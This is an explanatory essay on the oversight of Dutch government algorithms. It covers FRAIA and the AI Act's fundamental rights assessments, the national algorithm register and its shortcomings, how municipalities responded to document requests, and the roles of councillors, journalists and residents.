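A later Data School project, led by Muis with Schäfer as one of six team members, proposed a periodic "performance review" for AI systems, modelled on the one that employees have. According to Utrecht University, the review has four parts:

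- Tasks: what the system does, and whether its tasks or its code have changed.
- Performance: whether it makes mistakes and meets expectations.
- Organisation: who is responsible for it, and what they did about problems found in the last review.
- Development: whether the organisation could improve it or replace it with something better.

The team worked with two Dutch supervisory authorities, one for digital infrastructure and one for food and consumer products, which also helped fund the project. *AI auditing through performance appraisals* (2025), an article based on work with the same authorities, argues for documenting AI systems in a similar way to employees, because organisations already know how to hold regular appraisals and keep personnel files.

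The third part is the most valuable because it obliges the organisation to return to problems it has already found. A yearly review of the childcare benefits model might have forced someone to explain why nationality was still one of the indicators. The comparison with employees has limits because an algorithm cannot explain itself. The people who run it must answer instead, and they may prefer not to find anything wrong. The approach is still a proposal, and the article includes an invitation for others to examine whether it is workable.

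### From a Dutch motion to a European duty

In April 2022 a motion by GroenLinks and D66 to make FRAIA compulsory for public bodies using algorithms to evaluate people or help make decisions about them won broad support in the Dutch parliament. The cabinet responded that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment. But a motion is not a law, and in June 2024 Straatman and colleagues wrote that organisations were still not required to carry out a FRAIA.

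The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private organisations, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. FRAIA may fully or partly satisfy the duty, but Straatman and colleagues think it needs adjusting first.

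ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed Article 27 and called on the Commission to make its fundamental rights impact assessments effective. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing them to a checklist, much as project managers tried to do with DEDA. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed developers and users for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that many did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

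The European duty is narrower than the Dutch motion because it applies only to AI, while FRAIA also covers simple rules written by people. Tilburg's phone tracking used no AI, so Article 27 would not have required anyone to assess it.

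## Registers, councils and the press as checks on government algorithms

A completed DEDA poster or FRAIA form is of little use to a councillor who doesn't know the project exists. Schäfer therefore wants public bodies to explain their data projects without being asked. In the 2019 interview, Schäfer said a municipality should be as open about these projects as it is about a traffic plan, and explain what data it has, what it does with them and what it wants to achieve. If it intends to predict which pupils will drop out of school, it has to explain how it made the algorithm, what the predictions are based on and what happens to the data. The council and the press can then ask critical questions.

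The comparison with a traffic plan works better for algorithms that deal with school dropouts than for those that deal with fraud. Drivers can't do much harm with a traffic plan, but a landlord who knows how the city looks for abuses can change his methods. Utrecht kept details of its property enforcement secret for this reason, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for Bits of Freedom. Everyone can also see that a road is closed, whereas people whom an algorithm selects for investigation may never find out. These people most need openness about the algorithm, but it is also hardest to get in their case.

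Bagchi accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified but thinks it also serves as an excuse. Even when secrecy is justified, a council can ask how many people a model wrongly flagged, since knowing that number doesn't help anyone cheat.

### What the Dutch register contains

In the interview for Aarhus University, Schäfer described the algorithm registers in Finland, France and the Netherlands as attempts to provide more information "for scrutiny and eventually accountability". A register only supplies information, so accountability depends on somebody else using it.

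The Dutch national register opened on 21 December 2022. Public bodies fill in a web form, and each entry follows a fixed structure called the Publication Standard, whose final version dates from December 2023. An entry contains:

- administrative details;
- whether the algorithm is in use, in development or retired;
- the organisation's considerations, which should include drawbacks as well as benefits;
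- any impact assessments.

Anyone can search and download the entries in the Algorithm Register. According to its *Release notes* (2024), suppliers provide ready-made descriptions of products that many municipalities buy, and an organisation that publishes nothing can explain why.

The register started with 109 algorithms and had 291 by mid-February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu (2024), a news site for municipalities. By 4 September 2025 it had 1,074, of which municipalities had entered 662.

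Registration in the Algorithm Register is voluntary. The register's website had said that a legal duty to be transparent about algorithms would come, but in September 2025 state secretary Van Marum of the interior ministry wrote to parliament that a legal duty to register was not yet appropriate (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Van Marum preferred to turn the government's Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules for algorithms, into standards that an independent auditor can check. The leaders of a public body would then answer to its elected council for the auditor's findings.

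This is close to what Schäfer means by accountability, but practice fell far short of it. When the central government's audit service examined the framework at eight organisations, six had barely heard of it. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026).

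Central government has promised to register its algorithms for selecting people or cases by risk before the end of 2026. Organisations may leave out criteria that fraudsters could exploit, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). The Ministerie van Financiën reported that in 2025 the tax authority had 84 algorithms with a significant impact and had published 35 register entries. Customs had published all 48 of its own. The benefits agency, which was at the centre of the childcare scandal, did not plan to publish its entries until 2026.

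### What is missing from it

Before the national register existed, Cath and Jansen (2021) warned in *Dutch Comfort* against expecting much from registers. They were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, not to Schäfer. Floridi had praised the city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which had eight entries between them. Helsinki's were mostly chatbots. Amsterdam's were for checking parking, sorting complaints about public spaces, and estimating how likely it was that someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists.

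Systems for welfare and policing were missing from the registers, and Cath and Jansen thought the cities were unlikely to add them. While they were writing, Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage, and they could not tell why. One of the entries was for cameras that monitored whether people kept their distance during the pandemic.

Cath and Jansen also object that a city registers a system after deciding to use it. They call celebrating a visible but limited measure while ignoring who has power over whom "ethics theater". Schäfer could accept much of this, since he considers the decision to start a project the political one. But they also say that AI is rarely the right way to deliver public services. Schäfer disagrees, at least about data and algorithms in general, which he thinks give governments new ways to solve problems.

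Their prediction about sensitive systems has proved fairly accurate for municipalities. Tilburg registered thirteen algorithms at once, none of them for profiling or fraud detection, although Bagchi found that the municipality used some such algorithms. Central government set a date for registering risk-selection algorithms only after several parliamentary motions.

Bagchi also tested how open municipalities are by asking the ten largest for their impact assessments since January 2022 of algorithms that detect fraud or profile people by risk in welfare and enforcement. The law gives them four weeks to decide on the request, with a possible extension of two.

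| Municipality | Register entries, September 2025 | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Released documents three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Released documents three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | Nothing after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Published some documents after seven months without telling her |
| Groningen | 15 | Released documents within weeks |
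| Tilburg | 13 | Had no assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Called the request too large, then said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | Nothing after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Released documents on time |

The number of algorithms a city has registered is a poor guide to how open it is or how many it uses. Nijmegen had registered none but was the only city to answer on time, while The Hague had registered 37 and sent nothing. Rotterdam's own audit office identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms, more than three times as many as the city had registered.

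Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues, and Bagchi obtained documents on only eleven algorithms, too few to show how common any particular fault is, though the delays are much harder to dispute.

The documents she did get revealed more than a register entry probably would. Amsterdam had a project that reused existing data to find people entitled to income support, much like the kinder alternative to fraud detection that Schäfer suggested in 2019. In the minutes, officials said they were giving up a little privacy to protect people's livelihoods and that politicians should weigh this too. They also admitted they were still looking for a legal basis, which the project needed despite its good purpose and their awareness of the politics.

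The government's own auditors found similar problems when they checked 37 existing entries from ten central government organisations. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the considerations field listed almost only advantages, and the impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of cases. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Gemeente.nu reported that five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and that two called these algorithms a blind spot. This is especially worrying for municipalities, which buy much of their software.

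Schäfer does not defend the register as a success. In the conference paper *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects*, Muis, Schäfer and Straatman (2024) drew on the register and on algorithms they had reviewed with public bodies using FRAIA. They concluded that the register offered insight into how organisations document their algorithms and into "the flawed promise of transparency". The evidence against registers is therefore a stronger objection to relying on voluntary publication, which Schäfer also criticises, than to his demand for openness.

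### Useful to the people who fill it in

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people from public bodies that publish in registers and from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. Public bodies disclosed information selectively, and neither the authorities nor the watchdogs currently found registers useful. But Nieuwenhuizen calls the register "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" and suggests that it might discipline the public bodies themselves.

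Staff at the Dutch consumer and market regulator told NL Digital Government, a government website, that the national register had prompted them to update and expand their internal list of algorithms and to ask whether those algorithms were up to standard. This was a friendly interview, and a longer list does not prove that any algorithm improved. Still, the register plausibly had this effect, because several of the cities that Bagchi approached struggled to find out which algorithms they had.

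Schäfer considers the result mixed. He expected outsiders to use the information to hold the government to account, but so far they mostly have not. The benefit comes from officials having to think about what they are doing, which is also how DEDA is meant to work.

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) offers an explanation for the lack of outside use. Even an organisation that publishes all its code, documents and procedures is not transparent if the relevant audience does not understand them. Without a "critical audience", they argue, nobody can hold an algorithm to account. This supports Schäfer in one respect, since he always says who should be asking the questions. But it also means his position depends on whether councillors and journalists are able and willing to ask them.

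### Councillors who think it is not their job

The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the effects of technology on society, found that most councillors did not feel responsible for digital matters and said they knew too little to join the discussion or decide. They saw digitalisation as a technical process within the administration. Clausen and Schäfer summarise these findings in the handbook edited by Krause and colleagues.

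This is a serious problem for Schäfer's position, because an alderman's ability to explain an algorithm to the council achieves little if nobody there thinks it is their business. It also supports his diagnosis, because the councillors make the mistake he warns about and treat a political matter as a technical one. Amsterdam's audit office found the same mistake in the city's executive. It reported in 2023 that the executive did not take the difficult decisions on whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices.

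The Data School's answer is training and a website called the Digital Councillor. The website guides councillors through three steps, which match the stages of debate in a Dutch council:

1. Description. The councillors collect facts about the data, the organisation and the people affected. For a plan to predict welfare fraud, they would ask where the data come from, who can access them, whether the municipality has staff who can manage the project, and what it would mean for residents. Each question comes with an explanation and a sample answer.
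2. Judgement. Each party compares the project with its own programme and the coalition agreement, and considers what conditions to set.
3. Decision. The council weighs the values involved and decides on the proposal.

The second step allows for different ethical answers. A party that wants strict enforcement and a party that wants to protect claimants can use the same facts and vote differently, as one would expect if the decision is political.

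Participants in focus groups said the questions helped them understand digital projects and judge their political implications. The website was new when Clausen and Schäfer wrote about it, and they had no evidence that it affected debates or decisions. It also can't help a council that never hears about a project. A register could help such a council, and Andries Kok of the association of Dutch municipalities told Gemeente.nu that a register can trigger a good deal of council debate. But he opposed a duty to register until lawmakers had made its purpose clear and checked that municipalities could comply.

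Amersfoort is the best example of a council doing what Schäfer hopes for. After the city announced that it would use AI to identify welfare fraud, the left-wing party GroenLinks and Denk, a party that represents many people with a migration background, asked critical questions. The city commissioned an expert report on the planned algorithm and offered data ethics training to officials and councillors. It also set up an ethics committee of residents, which Clausen and Schäfer connect with the same debate. At the time of their 2023 chapter, the city was not using AI to identify welfare fraud.

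Clausen and Schäfer do not show that the questions stopped the algorithm. The childcare scandal had made any welfare algorithm a political risk, and they say the scandal made councils more alert. They add that parties that stand up for poorer residents are the most likely to intervene. In a municipality where these parties are weak, a welfare algorithm may well pass without much discussion.

### What journalists find without a register

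Journalists have often been a better check than councils. Follow the Money reported in 2024 that Breda had searched data on residents of deprived neighbourhoods for signs of fraud and organised crime, and had made intrusive home visits based on the results. The city knew it had no legal basis and had ignored its data protection officer. It had registered no algorithms, so no one could have discovered the case through the register.

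When the government announced a coronavirus app, technology journalists, campaigners and academics immediately criticised the plan. The government felt compelled to stream the developers' presentations live on YouTube and to put well-known critics on the selection committee. Clausen and Schäfer use this case to show what public pressure can achieve. But the app concerned the whole country during an emergency, and few municipal data projects attract as much attention.

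These cases support Schäfer's view that the press is an essential check, but they also show how much that check depends on chance. Cath and Jansen point out that using information to hold governments accountable often falls to a small group of underfunded and overburdened experts, campaigners and investigative journalists. If a city takes seven months to release its documents, a local reporter will probably have moved on to other stories.

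### A say for the people affected

In 2019 Schäfer had "serious doubts" about involving residents in data projects. Earlier attempts had not always succeeded, and participants were not representative of the population. He preferred an "expert approach", with open communication and accountability to the council and the press. He made an exception for a proposal to fit lampposts with cameras and microphones so that an algorithm could detect running, shouting or fighting. He said local residents must be able to discuss this because it affects their privacy.

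By that standard the exception should be much larger. A model that searches welfare claimants' records affects their privacy at least as much as a microphone in the street. The main difference is that the lampposts would monitor everyone who walks past, while the model affects a smaller and poorer group. If anything, that group needs a hearing more, because it is easier to outvote.

The point about representativeness is sound, but it applies to experts too. A panel of academics and data specialists does not resemble the people on welfare any more than a self-selected group of residents does. Elected councillors have a better claim to speak for the public, which is a good reason to leave the decision with them, but not to keep claimants from advising them.

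Schäfer later spoke more favourably of participation. In the interview with Aarhus University, he said citizens should be represented in decisions about regulating and buying digital services. He gave two examples of more inclusive deliberation: citizens sitting on municipal ethics committees, and the Scottish administration's dialogues with the public on how to use AI. He did not withdraw his earlier doubts, but the two views are compatible if citizens advise and elected politicians decide.

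Amersfoort's municipal committee consists of residents, and its advice is not binding. Rotterdam chose a panel of experts for the same purpose. Groningen's independent committee told the municipal executive that the city's data management was not good enough to make full use of generative AI and warned it against becoming dependent on Microsoft. This advice was useful, but the city could have got it from an IT consultant.

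Amsterdam offers better evidence for consulting people. The city asked its Participation Council about Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications for investigation. On the council's advice, it removed year of birth and some other data that had no substantive connection with fraud and could have led to age discrimination. Consultation improved the design, but the city later abandoned the algorithm because the risk of discrimination was still too high. Bagchi wants participation to be compulsory for algorithms that considerably affect citizens, both during development and when the city evaluates them.

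A person under investigation first needs to know that an algorithm was involved. Parliament has asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection has led to a decision about them, and to explain how they can object. So far the government has promised only general information, in the register and in privacy statements. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, individual notices must wait for a study of whether administrative law needs to change. Schäfer's traffic plan doesn't provide individual notices either, because it informs the public about a project rather than telling claimants about their own cases.

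### Enforcing the AI Act

European law will make some of this voluntary openness mandatory. The AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, and the duty to assess their impact on fundamental rights now applies from December 2027, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt*. The Dutch data protection authority has told organisations to start preparing.

The authority has coordinated the supervision of risky algorithms since 2023. Its budget will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The cut of about 5% applies to the whole budget and will not necessarily affect its work on algorithms, but it comes just as the authority should be preparing for more work.

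Organisations also decide for themselves whether a system counts as high-risk. Bagchi found that municipalities interpret the criteria differently and that no one effectively supervises their choices. Most of the algorithms in her documents were fairly simple, such as a rule that picks out everyone whose savings exceed the limit for welfare. Many of these will fall outside the AI Act.

Data protection law still applies to them, and the authority can enforce it when it has the staff. It placed Eindhoven under intensified supervision from March 2023 to March 2025 because the city had failed to report data breaches properly, skipped compulsory privacy assessments and kept residents' data too long.
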